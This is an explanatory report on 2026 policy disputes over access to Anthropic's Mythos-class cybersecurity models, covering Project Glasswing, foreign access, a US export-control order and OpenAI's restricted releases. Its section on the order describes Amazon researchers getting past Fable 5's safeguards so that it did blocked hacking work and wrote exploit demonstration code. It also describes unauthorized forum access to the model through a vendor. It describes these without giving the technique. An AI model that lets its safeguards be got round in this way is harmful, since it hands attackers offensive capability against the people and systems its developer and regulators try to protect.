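Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Some specialists suspected showmanship, and Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect another of the flaws Anthropic had advertised, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. His test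 is a good reason to be wary of the publicity, but recognising a flaw someone has already found is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

### Britain and China in April

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated Mythos Preview before the launch. On 1 June it was still the only known foreign government user, according to *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026).

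British companies waited longer. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said on 16 April that British financial institutions would get the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, complained that spring that British banks did not have it. In June, the telecoms company BT became the first British firm to join Glasswing publicly, according to Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026).

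Also in April, a representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic staff in Singapore and urged the company to give Beijing access. She did so outside the formal sessions of a meeting organised by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. Anthropic, whose country list already excluded China, refused, according to La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*.

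The request was unofficial, but American officials thought it almost certain that the Chinese government had approved and directed it. Officials at the White House's National Security Council were alarmed, and some in the administration saw the request as another sign that Beijing would try every possible route to the model. China's embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the exchange, and Anthropic would not discuss it, so the account relies on unnamed people who knew about the conversation.

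The alarm over this request seems out of proportion. Someone who asks for a model at a conference and is refused gains nothing, and informal contacts like this often prepare the way for talks between governments. The request is more useful as evidence of what China wants. Chinese officials argue that Anthropic and OpenAI are wrong to restrict access to their newest models so tightly, because China needs them to find flaws in its own critical infrastructure.

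That argument has some force, because former US officials say the government hopes its intelligence agencies can use the new AI to get into sensitive Chinese networks. But Anthropic could not have helped China protect its networks without also helping it attack others, and the company had already linked the Chinese state to one hacking campaign that used Claude Code. A promise from Beijing to use the model only for defence would have been almost impossible to check.

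The refusal seems to have worried Beijing. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, August 2026) describes the Chinese government as promoting open AI abroad while privately fearing a closed American model it cannot use.

### The users on the forum

A few members of a private online forum gained access to the model without Anthropic's permission on the day of its launch in April and kept using it regularly, according to a Bloomberg report two weeks later, summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, and its source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity work. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited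 Access to Mythos AI Model*.

The leak exposed an embarrassing weakness in a scheme that depends on choosing users carefully. Even if Anthropic turns down a think tank in Singapore, an intelligence service can still look for a careless contractor with access. The restriction is still useful because a small group with access can do less damage than if everyone had it.

### The White House objection

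At the end of April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of about 120. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials worried about misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without making the model less useful to the government. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign networks and helps protect American ones, was already using Mythos.

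An example with invented numbers illustrates the misuse worry. If each member had a 1% chance of letting the model reach someone who should not have it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 members and 70% with 120. To keep it at 40% with 120 members, Anthropic would have to cut each member's chance to about 0.4%, so a larger group needs stricter entry conditions. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* says the forum users' access reinforced officials' concerns. But that leak reportedly came through one of Anthropic's own vendors, so limiting the number of members would not have prevented it.

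The White House's concern about computing capacity was more about who would get access first than about danger. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors and that its new deals for more capacity would take time to help, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Neither of the White House's reasons was about foreigners as such, but foreign organisations had the most to lose from a freeze because the first members were mainly American.

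Press accounts of the objection mention no law that allowed the White House to forbid the expansion, but Anthropic had other reasons not to defy it. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk", a term usually reserved for foreign adversaries. While Anthropic and the Pentagon fought in court, the White House was considering an order that would let other agencies work around the label. By adding 70 members over the White House's objection, Anthropic would have risked losing that order.

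### The talks with the European Union

The European Commission was in talks with Anthropic about its models by 17 April, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026). By 11 May they had met four or five times, and the EU still had no access to Mythos Preview. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that OpenAI was meanwhile sharing its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the Commission's AI Office and with European businesses and governments. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI for Countries, said laboratories "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". That principle is sensible, and it also helped OpenAI win customers who were still waiting for access from Anthropic.

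The European Central Bank called eurozone banks together after learning that Mythos Preview had found flaws in financial software the banks widely used. According to The Next Web, European security agencies could not see those findings and so could not tell whether their own systems were affected. Finance ministers demanded access for their countries' banks and companies. After a meeting on 4 May, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who chairs the eurozone's finance ministers, said that Europe had to open channels of communication with Washington.

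European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May. A person familiar with the plans said any final decision on EU access would probably need the US government's approval (The Star, *EU girds for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, 2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission it would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Glasswing.

ENISA said the conditions were still under discussion. Dubois and Murgia reported that one unsettled point was how much access Anthropic would gain to the EU's own systems while ENISA used the model. An agency that checks its networks with the model may have to send details of them, including their weaknesses, to servers that American companies run. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that European officials also wanted rules for secure access.

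The European Commission and Anthropic were still discussing access to Claude Mythos when the US government issued its June order against two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 1 July the Commission said the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

### The June expansion

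On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet the company's security requirements first, but does not describe them. The expansion would bring the total to about 200, above the 120 that the White House had opposed five weeks earlier.

Anthropic said that the expansion came after it had worked closely with the US government and others for several weeks. IEP Bocconi's *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response* attributes it to an agreement with the Trump administration, the details of which are not known. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic had answered the two objections or officials had dropped them.

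Anthropic did not publish the new members' names or countries. According to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations*, one person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the countries were Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. Adding the United States makes 16 countries, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of "more than 15".

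The list shows where members are based, so a country can appear on it even if its government doesn't have the model. The table covers the foreign recipients whose names are known. Its sources are the Financial Times' list, as reported by The Free Press Journal, and, for recipients that confirmed they were joining, CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI*.

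| Recipient | Government or firm | Position in mid-June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Government body | Had tested the model before launch |
| Korea Internet & Security Agency | Government agency | Confirmed it was joining |
| NATO | Alliance of governments | Confirmed it was joining |
| ENISA | EU agency | Had an offer, but no agreed terms |
| Samsung, SK Telecom (South Korea) | Firms | Confirmed they were joining |
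| SK Hynix (South Korea) | Firm | Named in press reports |
| Swift, Euroclear (Belgium) | Firms that run financial networks | Named in press reports |
| BT (UK) | Firm | Joined publicly |

Only four of the known foreign recipients are public bodies, and none is a national army or intelligence service. There may be others, since Anthropic never published a list. Governments also benefit when a firm fixes software they use, and Anthropic said many of the new members maintain code that governments and other organisations rely on.

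### What the published criterion leaves out

Anthropic said the new members had in common the harm that a successful attack on their code could do. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not mention nationality or alliances.

This criterion explains some of the surprising entries on the Financial Times' list. Belgium has only about 12 million people, but it is home to Swift, which banks around the world depend on to send payment messages. The criterion doesn't explain why Brazil and Indonesia, each with more than 200 million people, are missing. A large Chinese payments company would easily meet it, but Anthropic would refuse the company under its country rules.

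Something besides potential harm must therefore have shaped the list. ComplexDiscovery notes that the list is mostly US allies and partner democracies, and that Anthropic has never described the expansion as open to every jurisdiction. In its April announcement, Anthropic called the model's abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". But a formal alliance was not required, since the list includes Switzerland, which is neutral, and India, which has no defence treaty with the United States. Brazil and Indonesia are not on the list although they hold elections, so being a democracy was not enough.

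Amodei told the Financial Times in April that he was excited for allied governments to use the technology to defend Ukraine and Taiwan, but neither is on the reported list. The UAE and Qatar are also missing, although investors from both had put money into Anthropic in May. If the list is complete, their absence is some evidence that Amodei kept his promise to employees that Gulf money would not buy access.

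Counting the people affected also puts small countries at a disadvantage. An attack that cut off power to all of New Zealand would be a national disaster, but it would affect only about 5 million people, a twentieth of Anthropic's figure. Because it has few places to offer, Anthropic can reasonably start with the software that protects the most people, though governments whose citizens depend on small local systems would rank those systems differently.

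### Countries without a member

A country does not need a Glasswing member to benefit from the project. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Nigeria gets the repair when it installs the update. But a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that update slowly are in more danger until they do. Outside members are also unlikely to examine software written for a single country, such as the system that runs its tax office. The countries left out are therefore least protected in the software they wrote themselves, and some of them have few specialists who could check it without the model.

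The Next Web objects that a private company decided on its own who would get access. Anthropic had said, "We are not confident that everybody should have access right now." Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, told Schaefer that selective distribution creates a bottleneck for access to this power, which affects Europe's technological independence.

By May, Anthropic was no longer deciding alone who got access. The White House had opposed one expansion of access, and the EU's access probably needed American approval. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, criticized Washington, saying Europe could not claim autonomy if the US government decided which models Europe could see. American involvement gives the choice some democratic oversight, but only from American voters. Neither Anthropic nor the White House published a reason for putting one ally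 ahead of another.

Schaefer also quotes Harry Law, a University of Cambridge researcher who defended Anthropic. Law thought the company might be trying to limit leaks and bureaucracy by giving access only to the best outside testers. He said Britain's institute had a proven record, while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". This is a good reason to let Britain test the model first, but it doesn't explain why European banks had to wait, because they wanted to check their own systems, not assess the model.

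The offer to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also did little to help the AI Office, which supervises the companies that make the models. The Commission gained the power to demand access to AI models under the EU's AI Act on 2 August, according to Pisonero Hernández. It is less clear how far that power covers a model that its maker does not sell in Europe. Anthropic would find it harder to claim that Mythos Preview was outside the EU market once companies there were using it.

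### Why Anthropic went slowly

Anthropic was cautious mainly because it had no reliable way to stop misuse. A bank testing its defences and a criminal planning a theft may ask the same question, so a filter strict enough to stop the criminal could also block the bank. In its June announcement, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. A week earlier, it had said it expected to bring models of this class to all its customers "in the coming weeks". Both statements could be true if the safeguards were nearly ready, but they gave foreign governments little idea of how long they would have to wait.

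There was also a shortage of people to make repairs. The first 50 or so members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck. The shortage is a good reason not to have ever more organisations search the same open-source software, but it is not much of a reason to refuse a foreign bank that would search its own code and has staff to fix what it finds.

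Anthropic's own forecast is a reason not to wait too long to widen access. The company expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, and feared that some might release them without safeguards. A foreign bank that gets no access before then could face attackers with an equally good tool, without having had the chance to use Mythos Preview on its own systems. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, Glasswing's 200 members would be 0.1% of them.

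In October 2026 Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic says the scheme is for "qualifying security professionals", and its notice, like the June criterion, does not mention nationality.

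## The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Until June 2026, the US government had influenced Anthropic's choice of foreign customers through objections and private talks. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export control law to require a licence before any foreigner could use the company's two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order eighteen days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was legal.

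### Three models with similar names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, but an older model, Opus 4.8, answered users' questions about certain sensitive subjects, such as hacking or biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners that already had Claude Mythos Preview, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026).

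The Commerce Department's order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, which should include Mythos Preview, the April model that members of Project Glasswing used to look for software flaws. Many commentators call both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 "Mythos", which makes the order look wider than it was.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
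| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and Anthropic shut both models down within hours | None | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted a list of trusted partners | None | More than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the order | None until the next day | US institutions |
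| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | The public, worldwide | US institutions, with talks continuing about other partners |

### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and addressed it to Dario Amodei. Commerce does not have to publish "is informed" letters like this one, but Bloomberg obtained it and published it on 16 June.

News Times (2026) carried Bloomberg's account of the wording. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence before it exported either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the transactions this covered:

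- sending the model out of the United States;
- sending it from one foreign country to another;
- passing it on within a foreign country;
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States.

Anthropic risked civil and criminal penalties if it went ahead without licences, but it could apply for them through a government website, so the order was not formally a ban. However, individual licences suit a product with one buyer, such as a machine tool, and Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people.

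The fourth item on the list is a deemed export, which is how the order applied to people in New York and San Francisco. Organisations not incorporated in the United States also counted as foreign. A Canadian working at an American bank on a temporary visa would need a licence, but a Canadian colleague with a green card would not. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) described the order as limiting the models to US citizens, which is slightly too narrow because it leaves out green card holders.

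### Foreign employees

Commerce's definition also covered Anthropic's own engineers. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem the government was worried about. He also thought a lasting control would make it very hard for American AI companies to recruit abroad.

On 26 June, Commerce exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the trusted partners from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. For the next four days, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could apparently use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, which had more safeguards. Commerce probably based the exemption on who would receive each model rather than on the models themselves. It knew who would get Mythos 5, while Fable 5 would go to anyone who signed up.

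Tech Policy Press noted that Commerce's exemption explicitly waived the licence for deemed exports, so Commerce still regarded a foreign employee's use of the model in California as something it could license.

### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach foreign military-intelligence users. Lutnick warned of this risk and named China and Russia, according to a Reuters report carried by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

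The rule on military intelligence covers a short list of countries, but the order covered Norway as well as China. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), calls a worldwide requirement based on that rule unprecedented. Commerce could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer would probably use an account in a third country, and a control on China alone would not cover it. That is a fair reason to look beyond China, but the officer could just as easily use an American front company, and the order did not restrict American companies.

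Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the statute requires before a technology counts as "emerging" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Commerce could argue that interim controls exist for cases too urgent for that process, though the argument would be easier to accept if officials had explained the urgency in writing.

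Both provisions also require an export, and Commerce had long not treated remote use of software as one. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS, Commerce's export-control office, explained that potential access to an item is not a release of it, and that merely seeing the item briefly is not necessarily one. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees the weights or the code. The essay suggests another defence for Anthropic, since the regulations exempt software that its maker has widely disseminated. The two defences would be awkward to combine, because if letting the public use Fable 5 counts as disseminating it, then use starts to look like a transfer of the model.

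Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein distinguished three things Commerce might be controlling: the weights, dangerous answers, or all use of the model. The weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have affected only staff. A control on all use could be justified only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop dangerous answers. The published letter covered the models as a whole, which is the hardest of the three to defend.

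In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model with both civilian and military uses is just what they are for. This is a good argument for giving Commerce the power, but it is less convincing as evidence that Commerce already had it, because the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access.

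Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could have taken the more orderly route of using an existing holding category for newly controlled items and publishing a technical threshold. Every developer would have known which models the government considered dangerous, and OpenAI's models would have faced the same test as Anthropic's.

### Why Anthropic shut everyone out

Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The second claim is hard to dispute for Fable 5. Anthropic had been asking some users for a passport or other photo ID since April, but an Indian passport does not show whether its holder also has a green card. Anthropic also could not see who used Fable 5 through its business customers' products. Some of those customers may not have known they were using it, because some tools switch to the newest model automatically.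 Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for such tools.

Even a good check would have left Anthropic at legal risk. If a million foreign users had tried to get in and the check had wrongly admitted one in a thousand, a thousand people would have gained access, and each case could have counted as an unlicensed export.

Unlike Fable 5, Mythos 5 was available only to a small number of organisations that Anthropic had vetted. Some of the American ones, such as defence contractors, already have to know which of their employees are foreign. Anthropic could perhaps have kept the model running for any organisation that certified in writing that only US citizens and permanent residents would use it. Its two public statements do not mention this option. The certifications would have taken days to arrange, and many large technology firms would have struggled to provide them because their security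 teams include foreigners. Commerce seems to have recognised this difficulty when it cleared the trusted partners and their foreign staff together.

Before the letter arrived, Anthropic may also have been able to withdraw Fable 5 for a while and perhaps keep Mythos 5 available. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the White House's former AI czar, says officials first asked the company to fix Fable 5 or take it down, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic thought the flaw was minor, and it may have feared that every later complaint about a model would bring the same request.

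Anthropic shut the models down completely, so American customers lost them along with foreign ones, and Commerce came under pressure at home as well as from allies. This helped Anthropic, but nothing suggests that it was the motive, and the legal risk is enough to explain the decision.

### The way round Fable's safeguards

The two sides agree on the immediate cause. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor and a supplier of its computing power, found a way to get Fable 5 to do cybersecurity work that its safeguards were supposed to block. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with the administration.

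Sacks and Anthropic disagree about how serious the technique was. Sacks said it made a "cyber weapon" operable. On the night of the order, Anthropic said it had seen the technique find only a few simple, already known flaws. By 30 June it had reviewed Amazon's report and added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. All eight could write the same demonstration.

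This is good evidence that the technique, as Amazon reported it, gave an attacker nothing new, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. But it does not fully address the government's concern. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, and officials had just learned that someone could get past one of them. They could reasonably wonder whether a more determined attacker would get further. Anthropic replied that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

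The government had also examined Fable 5 before its release, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved the launch. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own researchers had a higher opinion of the original safeguards than the order implied.

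### The South Korean telecoms company

The day after the order, Albergotti reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic responded that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the Fable 5 bypass and the export controls.

Later reports identified the group as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, which Anthropic had admitted to Glasswing in early June. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center*, citing WIRED, says that days before the order, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the company's access, which Anthropic did immediately. Anthropic's denial covered only the later conversations, so it is compatible with this account, but it did not mention that officials had recently asked Anthropic to remove a customer because of China.

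The Washington Post's account suggests that officials were also annoyed at how they found out who had access. As The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* retells it, the administration approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic had given it. Anthropic then disclosed that about 50 more had access and took several days to name them, and the administration began looking at export controls during the delay. Gizmodo also concludes from the Post's report that the White House was ready to act against Mythos well before Fable 5 came out. The Asia Business Daily calls the model Mythos 5, but Anthropic announced the expansion of access a week before it released Mythos 5, so the dispute must have begun over Mythos Preview.

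The evidence against SK Telecom is thin. It earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there. It once owned about 6.6% of China Unicom, a state-owned operator, but sold the stake in 2009. It still has an investment worth about $17 million in a joint venture with China Unicom, so its claim to have no ties to China is a little too strong. Its parent, SK Group, has much larger Chinese interests, including in semiconductors. But the group's chipmaker, SK Hynix, received access in the same expansion, and the reports do not say that the White House objected to it. Anthropic named SK Telecom as a local partner when it opened an office in Seoul on 17 June, five days after the order.

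Neither explanation accounts for the whole order. Suspicion of SK Telecom doesn't explain why the public lost Fable 5, since the company had already lost its access. The bypass doesn't explain the restriction on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get round and went only to vetted partners. Both concerns together would explain why Commerce covered both models, and AI News' *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* (2026), a copy of the WIRED article, describes Amazon's finding as compounding the earlier worry. More simply, Commerce may have restricted both products because they are the same underlying model.

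Some people suspected the order came from a grudge, because the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court over the company's refusal to allow certain military uses of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, though at the government's request rather than under an order.

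### What Anthropic changed

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials almost daily after the order. Wingrove and Metz report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick during the talks and that Amodei stayed out, which reduced friction.

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

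Anthropic made several promises to the US government as well:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the model and its safeguards before release.
- It will quickly tell them about significant new ways round its safeguards.
- It will set up teams, and set aside computing power, for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

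Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. One of the scale's four criteria is how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools can do. By Anthropic's account, the technique behind the June order would have scored low on that criterion. An agreed scale might have prevented the dispute if officials had accepted the company's scoring.

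None of the published promises restricts foreign customers, although the order's stated reason was the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence services. Stronger safeguards make the model less useful to a foreign spy with an ordinary account. Still, Commerce accepted changes that addressed Amazon's finding, which suggests that by then the finding mattered more than SK Telecom did. According to the German broadcaster DW, the withdrawal letter, seen by Reuters, also refers to Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks.

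### Objections at home and abroad

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions, and about 100 had signed by the following week. The signatories included people from Nvidia and Adobe, as well as Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. They wrote that models in this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good". If they were right, the order took a tool from defenders while leaving attackers with near equivalents. The argument is a little uncomfortable for Anthropic, which says Mythos 5 does this work better than any other model.

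Investors worried about lost markets. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that anything more than a temporary interruption would be bad news for American technology firms, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026).

Foreign governments went without access for longer than American companies, and the 26 June list was entirely American. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials in Europe and other allied countries were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington, and the European Commission had warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". The order treated staff at Britain's AI Security Institute as foreign persons, although the institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release.

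Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding allied governments and their safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that countries would need in a crisis, such as an AI-enabled financial crash. It also objects that restricting a model around its release does nothing to slow the development of the next one. Chatham House says the EU was offered access in early June and lost it days later. That overstates the loss, because the EU was offered Mythos Preview and its cybersecurity agency had not yet agreed terms. The order made the EU's position less certain but did not take away a model the EU was using.

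Days before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block dangerous releases. Anthropic objected to how the government had acted, arguing that such decisions should go through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, developers could release nothing.

An administration official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to act, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Officials believed Amazon's findings were proof enough. After the partial clearance, Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, said the department had worked for two weeks to "ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security".

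The strongest argument in this defence is the need for speed. A formal rule would have taken months, and if the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, each day would have mattered. But officials who act that fast should be able to explain the danger soon afterwards. Commerce gave Anthropic no specific details in its letter. When Commerce eased the order, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the company had met the government's concerns.

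### Who chooses Anthropic's foreign customers now

For two weeks, Anthropic could not choose foreign customers for either model. On 26 June, Commerce attached a list of approved organisations to its letter, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic's role was to restore access for the listed organisations.

When Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, the company regained the legal right to decide whether to export the two models. Lutnick announced that exports, including deemed exports, no longer needed a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Commerce still claims the power to impose such controls, and it can send another letter without warning. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, had asked the court to cancel the order a week before Commerce withdrew it, so the judge may never have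 to decide whether it was lawful.

That threat is greater for some sales than for others. Cutting off Fable 5 hurt American users and alarmed investors, and the order lasted less than three weeks, so any administration would find it hard to sustain a long ban on foreign use of a popular product. Removing one foreign member from a small programme does Washington almost no harm. SK Telecom had passed Anthropic's screening and had no known Chinese shareholding that would have excluded it under the ownership rule. It lost access at the White House's request, before Commerce had sent any letter.

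Anthropic now has more reason to consult the US government before offering its models abroad. On the day the controls ended, the company said it was free to offer Fable 5 worldwide (also reported in Bove, 2026) but would "continue to coordinate with the government" on giving Mythos 5 to international partners.

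## OpenAI's restricted releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI limited the release of two frontier models in 2026. In June, at the White House's request, it initially gave GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. In September, under its own safety policy, it limited access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Neither decision was mainly about foreign governments. By November, though, OpenAI was supplying cybersecurity models to NATO, an EU agency and several European governments, and it had not said whether any of them had access to Astra's full hacking abilities.

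### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. The White House had withdrawn an earlier version after technology executives had already arrived for the signing, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order* (2026). Officials had considered a 90-day review of new models but settled on 30 days, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*.

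The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. It told officials to design a procedure with these steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests of its hacking abilities.
2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
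3. The developer and the government work together to select those partners.

A company that wanted to give its partners a covered model on 1 March could therefore let officials test it from 30 January. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before everyone else does.

Companies can decline to take part, and the order rules out reading this procedure as a mandatory licence. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a foreign ministry left off a partner list could not sue under it. The order does not mention allied governments. The partners are supposed to help protect critical infrastructure, and the order's examples of organisations that need better tools, such as rural hospitals and community banks, are American.

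### The first users of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to restrict who got GPT-5.6 at first, according to a person familiar with the request cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials made the request while they were still designing the procedure in the executive order.

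OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June in three versions: Sol (the most powerful), Terra, and Luna (faster and cheaper). It limited access to all three to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

Accounts differ on who chose the partners. Axios' source called them "government-approved partners". OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean that it sent officials a list just to inform them. Sam Altman's comments suggest that officials had more say. He wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as Fatimah reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). The post, as quoted, does not show whether officials had added or rejected anyone.

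Altman had an obvious commercial reason to object, but his distinction between testing a model and choosing its customers is sensible. Officials can test a model without knowing who will use it, whereas choosing customers requires a judgment about each one. The government sometimes knows things about a customer that a company does not, such as whether a foreign intelligence service has got into a telecoms firm's network. That is a good reason to let officials object to particular customers, but a weaker reason to let them draw up the list.

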